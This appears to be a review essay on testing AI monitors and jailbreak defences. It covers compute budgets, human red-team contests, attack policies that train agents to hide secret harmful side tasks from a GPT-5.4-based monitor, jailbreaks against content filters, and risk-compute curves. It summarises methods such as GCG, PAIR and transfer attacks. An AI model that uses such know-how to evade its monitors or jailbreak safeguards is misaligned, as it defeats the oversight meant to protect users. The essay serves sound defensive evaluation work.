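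Nasr and colleagues put no tight limit on computing power because they wanted to know whether a defence works, not how much computing power it takes to break one. They argue that a defence offers no real security if a cluster of graphics processors can break it in 24 hours. That is a fair standard for someone who claims to have solved the problem. But an operator who mainly faces casual attackers benefits more from knowing how much computing power an attack needs, since most of those attackers wouldn't run a cluster for a day. The researchers accept that detectors can be worth having because they block unsophisticated attacks and are easy to install.

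Human attackers are another resource that testers often lack. Nasr and colleagues ran a contest with 40 challenges and $20,000 in prizes, and the more than 500 participants together beat every challenge. On a selected subset of the challenges, the automated search succeeded in 69% of cases and the participants in 100%. A test that relied on the search alone would therefore have missed about three in ten of these weaknesses. However, a challenge counted as beaten if just one of the hundreds of participants succeeded, so the comparison does not show that a typical participant was better than the search.

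Testing budgets may also be getting tighter relative to the task, while attackers can keep working after a model is released. Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up* (2026) reports that rising computing costs are squeezing the researchers who evaluate frontier models, and that some testers get far less time with a model before its release than they used to.

### Rules that only testers follow

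Young left out commercial monitors such as OpenAI's moderation service and Anthropic's classifiers because their terms of service restrict adversarial testing. An attacker would ignore those terms. Because of the restrictions, independent evidence tends to come from monitors that anyone can download, and companies have more say over who tests the rest. Commercial monitors may be better, but that claim also needs evidence, and one of them, Model Armor, was about as easy to defeat as two of the three open detectors.

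Other rules come from the design of the test. The contest gave 5,000 points for a successful attack and deducted points for every token in it, to encourage ingenuity. Real attackers have no reason to keep their attacks short. The deduction evidently did little to distort the result, since the participants beat the defence anyway. But if they had failed on some challenges, it would have been unclear whether the defence or the scoring had stopped them.

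Requirements meant to make a test more realistic can also make a monitor look more robust than it is. Requiring natural-sounding text does this when only a machine will read the message. Limiting the number of changed words, banning strange spelling or requiring a single message can also hide weaknesses.

Testers can check each constraint by asking what would happen to a real attacker who broke it. If the message would fail to arrive, or the answer would be useless to the attacker, the constraint belongs in the test. If breaking it would only breach the tester's contract or lead an ethics board to object, the constraint may be unavoidable, but the measured attack success rate is then too low by an unknown amount. Testers can sometimes estimate that amount by having a separate team study the forbidden step, as Clymer and colleagues propose for the step of getting around account bans.

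### When the attacker is the agent itself

Developers who monitor their own agents have an extra difficulty, because the attacker they worry about may not exist yet. Most current agents do not routinely try to get past monitors, so testers have to produce the bad behaviour themselves. In a typical test, an agent receives an ordinary main task from a user and a secret, harmful side task. The testers then measure the miss rate, which is the share of transcripts containing an attempt at the side task that the monitor fails to flag. They call the method that generates these attempts an attack policy.

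In *Attack Policy Selection can Mislead Monitor Evaluators*, a study from the UK AI Security Institute, Griffin, Makins and colleagues (2026) tested how much the choice of attack policy matters. They varied only the attack policy and kept the monitor, deployment scenario and tasks the same. The monitor was based on GPT-5.4, and OpenAI had previously run it in production.

| Attack policy | Share of harmful attempts missed |
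|---|---|
| Reinforcement learning, least to most effective level of optimisation | 0.5% to 20.8% |
| Optimised prompting, at its best | 6.4% |
| Transcript editing, at its best | 23.0% |

A developer could therefore report that this monitor misses one harmful attempt in 200, or nearly one in four, without changing the monitor. If an agent made ten independent attempts, the chance of at least one going unflagged would be about 5% at the lowest miss rate and 93% at the highest, a difference that could easily change a release decision.

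Both effort and method affected the miss rate. Within reinforcement learning, more optimisation accounted for a fortyfold difference. But the highest miss rate observed with optimised prompting was only 6.4%, so testers who had used only that method might have concluded that attacks could not raise it further. The researchers also developed the attack policies against other monitors, never the OpenAI one, and the attacks still worked on it. An attacker who could practise on the OpenAI monitor might do even better, although a deployed agent would seldom get that opportunity.

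The transcripts in such a test stand in for dangerous behaviour that a future agent might show, but they can contain signs of how they were produced. Griffin and colleagues found transcripts in which the agent reasoned about a "side task" that was not in the instructions given to the monitor. A monitor might flag such a transcript only because this reasoning makes no sense in context. An agent that had devised its own harmful plan would have no reason to use that phrase, so a monitor that relied on it would perform better in the test than in use.

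For this reason, Griffin and colleagues want developers who report a miss rate to also give what they call a legitimacy argument, explaining why the test transcripts are informative about the behaviour the monitor would face in deployment. A developer who says the test is conservative, meaning harder than reality, also needs to justify that claim. After these results, a test with only basic attack methods would be hard to defend in this way. But a high miss rate does not by itself make a test conservative, and the researchers say that how to make such an argument convincing is an open problem.

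The case for leaving an attack out of a test also depends on what agents can do at the time. Taylor and colleagues have been tracking the properties that make frontier models possible to monitor, and report that many are weakening, some faster than they expected. If a test left out an attack because last year's agent could not carry it out, testers need to check whether each new model can.

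## When do tests make a monitor look less robust than it is?

Testers can overstate how often attacks succeed by using inputs that nobody could send, such as token sequences that no text produces, or by relying on judges that mistake harmless answers for harmful ones. They can also do so by giving the attacker too much information, leaving out the safeguards around the monitor, or counting one lucky success as a reliable attack.

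### Information and attempts that attackers lack

People who attack a deployed system often learn very little from it. *Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients* (Apruzzese, Anderson and colleagues, 2022) describes Facebook's four layers of defence against spam. The first looks for automated activity, the second for fake or stolen accounts, and the third for behaviour that ordinary users don't show. Only the fourth examines the content of a post, with classifiers like those that most research papers attack. A blocked spammer usually can't tell which layer blocked them, and may get two different responses to the same post.

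In many tests, an attack program can query the monitor directly as often as the tester likes, and it receives a score each time. Nasr and colleagues used such scores in the search that broke most of the detectors they tested. On a live service, a defence like Facebook's first layer might well stop a program that sends thousands of queries in an hour, and account bans would stop many slower ones. These tests better represent an attacker who has stolen the monitor or built a good imitation of it, and can query that copy without limit.

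### A monitor without the rest of the system

Xin, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Jailbreaking Attacks vs. Content Safety Filters*, count a jailbreak as successful only if a single attempt gets past both the model's refusals and the filters around the model. Let $M(P)$ be the model's answer to a prompt $P$. A filter $F$ returns 1 for text that it flags, and a judge $J$ returns 1 for a harmful answer. The attack succeeds only if

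$$F(P) = 0, \quad F(M(P)) = 0 \quad \text{and} \quad J(M(P)) = 1.$$

Earlier studies had mostly tested jailbreaks on models without filters. Xin and colleagues ran ten jailbreak methods on seven models and checked the prompts and answers with several filters. The table shows some of the results for Mistral-7B, a small open model.

| Jailbreak | Success without a filter | Not flagged by OpenAI's moderation tool | Not flagged by LlamaGuard |
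|---|---|---|---|
| AutoDAN | 98% | 37% | 13% |
| PAIR | 94% | 18% | 9% |
| TAP | 98% | 28% | 8% |
| DrAttack | 67% | 29% | 26% |
| Adaptive | 99% | 0% | 0% |

The last two columns include attempts that the model refused, so the success rate for the whole system may be lower still. But these jailbreaks target a model's refusals, and nobody had adjusted them to the filters. Even the one called "Adaptive" adapts to the model, not to the filters. The results show that filters stop many existing jailbreaks, but an attacker who designs around them may do much better. Nasr and colleagues report that their attacks still worked against several detectors combined.

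Xin and colleagues also found that nearly every technique was detectable by at least one filter. That result depends on choosing the best filter for each attack after the fact. A service that ran all the filters would have to accept the false alarms from each.

Testing a monitor by itself leaves out the model's refusals, so the share of harmful requests the monitor misses overstates the risk from the whole system. The developer still needs that figure because it shows how much protection would remain if a new jailbreak defeated the refusals.

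### One success in many tries

Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (2026), in *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks*, compared eight attacks on three open models. Changing the number and arrangement of attempts reversed the ranking of two of the attacks. An invented example shows how this can happen. Attack A always works on half of the requests and never on the others. Attack B has a 5% chance of working each time, whatever the request. With one try per request, A succeeds on 50% of requests and B on 5%. With 50 tries, A still succeeds on 50%, but B succeeds on

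$$1 - 0.95^{50} \approx 92\%.$$

The 92% figure is right for a user who can try 50 times and recognise a good answer, but far too high for an attacker who gets only one try. *Prompt Optimization and Evaluation for LLM Automated Red Teaming* (2025) proposes running each attack prompt many times and reporting the share of runs that succeed, which would show that B is unreliable.

Rare successes still matter because, as Nguyen and colleagues point out, repeated sampling can bring out harmful answers from a model that refused at first. They recommend giving every attack the same number of attempts and reporting how failures accumulate.

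### The case for assuming a well-informed attacker

Researchers disagree about which attacker a test should represent, and therefore about whether test conditions that are generous to the attacker are a mistake. One side starts from Kerckhoffs's principle, which holds that a cipher should stay secure even if the enemy knows everything about it except the key.

Carlini, Athalye and colleagues (2019), in *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness*, apply the principle to machine learning. They accept a secret only if the defender can easily replace it after a leak and attackers can't work it out by querying the system. Random numbers drawn afresh for each input can qualify. A fixed random vector added to every output does not, because an attacker can recover it by subtracting the expected output from the observed one. A monitor's parameters look like a poor secret by this standard, since replacing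 them means training a new monitor and attackers can learn about them from its responses.

Attackers may also gain full access later to a model that is closed today, as *A Marauder's Map of Security and Privacy in Machine Learning* (2018) warns. Computing costs fall too, so a test that uses ample computing power, like that of Nasr and colleagues, covers attacks that may become cheap in a few years.

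Searching for the worst case can also reveal failures that random testing would miss. Carlini and colleagues calculate that if a system fails on one input in a billion, a million random trials have about a 0.1% chance of finding a failure.

Under Kerckhoffs's principle, secrecy should not be the main protection, but it can be one measure among several, according to *The Pitfalls of "Security by Obscurity"* (2025). Developers therefore don't have to publish everything. An operator can hide a monitor's scores from users and still ask testers to attack the monitor with the scores visible.

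### The case for studying what attackers do

Apruzzese and colleagues, some of whom worked at Meta and the security company Norton, want threat models to include what an attack costs and what the attacker gains. They object that research has drifted away from deployed systems. Of 88 papers on attacks and defences at the leading security conferences from 2019 to 2021, only 20% included experiments on real machine learning systems, and 27% never mentioned costs.

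Their main field evidence comes from a commercial detector of phishing pages, which imitate real websites to steal passwords. In July 2022, the detector could not confidently classify 9,174 pages that imitated the 40 most targeted sites, and it passed them to human analysts. Two of the researchers went through about 4,600 of these pages to find 100 that might have been deliberate attempts to fool the detector. Attackers had used simple tricks, such as restyling the company's name (25 pages), blurring the logo (23) and cropping images (20). The researchers thought it unlikely that anyone had computed gradients to make these pages, though they could not rule it out.

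The sample is seriously limited because it contains only pages the detector was unsure about. An attack that worked perfectly would have made the detector confident that the page was harmless, so the page would never have reached an analyst. Public incident reports have a similar gap. A search of a database of more than 1,600 AI failures returned only two results for "evasion" and six for "adversarial machine learning", but the database can't include attacks that nobody noticed.

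Apruzzese and colleagues also studied a 2021 contest in which participants altered ten phishing pages to get past seven detectors without changing how the pages looked. Four teams got every page past every detector, using 320, 343, 608 and 9,982 queries. Organisers ranked them by queries, but the query counts are a poor guide to effort. The team with 9,982 queries had automated them and may have done the least work of all. The winning team of two people made its last submission on day 42, whereas the third-placed contestant, working alone, had finished on day 12. The winners probably did not work for all 42 days, though, because they had waited to see how others did.

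Newer papers add more arguments than field data. *A No-Defense Defense Against Gradient-Based Adversarial Attacks on ML-NIDS* (2026), which covers network intrusion detectors, still relies on earlier work for its claim that no concrete evidence shows real intruders using gradients. Evidence from phishing and network traffic also may not apply to chatbots, whose users can easily try many wordings and share the ones that work.

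### How each side answers the other

Whether attackers compute gradients matters less for language models than for image models. Nasr and colleagues consider gradient methods unreliable on text and generally recommend attacks that work with words directly. Their human participants, who computed no gradients, did better than the automated search. *Evaluating the Robustness of a Production Malware Detection System* (2025) suggests that even in malware detection, an attacker without gradients could run much the same search by trying random changes and keeping the best. The dispute is therefore mostly about how much attackers know and how hard they will try.

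Those who favour realistic tests doubt that attackers will know everything. *Adversarial Learning in Statistical Classification* (2019) argues that an attacker who knows even the threshold of a secret detector must have an insider's help, so a fair test would include the organisation's defences against insiders. Apruzzese and colleagues accept that researchers may study attackers with perfect knowledge, but think it reasonable for companies with limited money to deal with common threats first. *SpacePhish* (2022) also says that worst cases are the exception in practice.

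One counterargument is that attackers' past methods depended on the defences they faced. Phishers blur logos because blurring works, and if it stopped working they would have a reason to try something harder. Apruzzese and colleagues concede in a 2023 poster that real attackers may compute gradients, though no one can prove it yet.

There seems to be a strong case against relying on a secret design to protect a language model monitor, because attacks made without any knowledge of MELON's design still usually got past it. The argument for realistic constraints is stronger for scores and bans, because an operator decides whether users see the monitor's scores and how quickly to close an account. A test that ignores those choices leaves out protections that would slow down real attackers.

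### Success as a function of effort

Testers can report how the attack success rate grows with the attacker's budget instead of choosing a single budget. Clymer and colleagues proposed measuring the budget in hours of human work. *Risk Under Pressure* (Ehghaghi, Ecsedi and colleagues, 2026) measures it in computation. The paper borrows the idea of a work factor from classical security, where the term means the computational effort needed to break a system.

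They measure effort in floating-point operations, the basic arithmetic steps of a computer. Running a model with $N$ parameters on $L$ tokens takes about $2NL$ operations, and computing gradients takes about twice as many again. The compute budget covers the target model's answers, any gradients, any second model that writes the attacks, and the judge that checks the answers. For each number of steps $\lambda$, the researchers calculate the average computation per request, $\bar{C}(\lambda)$, and the share of requests on which the attack has succeeded, $R(\lambda)$. Plotting $R$ against $\bar{C}$ gives a risk-compute curve. They summarise the curve by the computation at which the attack reaches a 50% success rate:

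$$C_{0.5} = \min_\lambda \{\bar{C}(\lambda) : R(\lambda) \ge 0.5\}.$$

The researchers tested ten open models with at most 8 billion parameters, using 200 harmful requests from HarmBench and 100 from another benchmark. The attacks were GCG, PAIR and JailBroken, which picks at random from eight ready-made ways to disguise a request. Each attack had up to ten steps. The table gives some of the HarmBench results, with $C_{0.5}$ in trillions of operations.

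| Model | JailBroken, $C_{0.5}$ | JailBroken, success after ten steps | GCG, $C_{0.5}$ | GCG, success after ten steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tulu 3 8B, trained on example answers | 52.4 | 50% | Not reached | 31% |
| The same, after preference training | 40.9 | 67% | 521.2 | 52% |
| The same, after reinforcement learning | 25.7 | 90% | 503.6 | 54% |
| Qwen2.5 0.5B | 8.2 | 99% | 20.0 | 99% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 22.8 | 94% | 399.7 | 73% |
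| Qwen3 4B | 21.2 | 86% | Not reached | 36% |
| Qwen3 4B, with safety training | 24.5 | 83% | 189.0 | 67% |

Later training made Tulu 3 easier to attack. Extra safety training made Qwen3 4B slightly harder to break with ready-made disguises but much easier to break with GCG. Against PAIR, the version with safety training was weaker at small attack budgets and stronger at large ones, so a tester using a single budget could have ranked either version first. The effort needed to break the safety-trained model also varied about fivefold between topics, with cybercrime requiring the least and harassment the most.

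GCG needs access to the target model's parameters, but an attacker can run it on an open model and send the resulting text to a closed one. In a test with Qwen3-8B standing in for the closed model, this attack succeeded on 15% of requests. The success rate levelled off after the first few steps, so more compute would probably not have helped. The open model was Qwen2.5-0.5B according to the paper's results section, but a version of Tulu 3 according to its methods section.

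Some of the apparent differences in robustness come from the way Ehghaghi and colleagues count computation. Breaking the largest Qwen2.5 model with GCG took 20 times as much computation as breaking the smallest, but the larger model has about 14 times as many parameters, so each pass through it takes about 14 times as much computation. Much of the increase therefore comes from running a bigger model. When an attacker queries a hosted chatbot, the provider supplies most of that computation.

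None of these attacks needed much computation in practice. GCG runs took three to ten hours on one graphics processor for 200 requests, or roughly one to three minutes per request. "Not reached" means only that ten steps were too few, and GCG normally runs for far longer. Ehghaghi and colleagues did not try attacks adapted to a particular defence, and they tested models' refusals instead of separate monitors. Their method would work for monitors too, but it counts only computation, so it would have left out the days of human work behind the winning entry in the phishing contest.

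### Worst-case tests and estimates of present risk

A worst-case test that finds no attack can support a claim of safety. If skilled testers with full knowledge, visible scores and no bans search for weeks without success, attackers who have fewer advantages and can send only the same kinds of input will probably fail too. The test still cannot prove that no attack exists, and Nasr and colleagues write that it can at most "fail to prove that the defense is broken".

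If the test finds an attack, the monitor has a weakness, but the developer doesn't know how many real attackers would find it. An attack that takes 50,000 queries with visible scores may be impractical for nearly everyone on a service that hides scores and bans accounts. Testers need realistic conditions to estimate current risk. Clymer and colleagues' imaginary developer also needs a representative set of harmful requests, and testers who are more skilled on average than the novices they represent, so that the estimate is cautious.

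A realistic test cannot show what will happen after someone publishes a new jailbreak or steals the monitor. Clymer and colleagues therefore have the developer estimate the risk a month ahead, including the case in which the safeguards suddenly stop working. They arbitrarily chose a month to represent the time it takes to notice a rising risk and respond. An operator that needs three months to retrain its monitor would have to look three months ahead.
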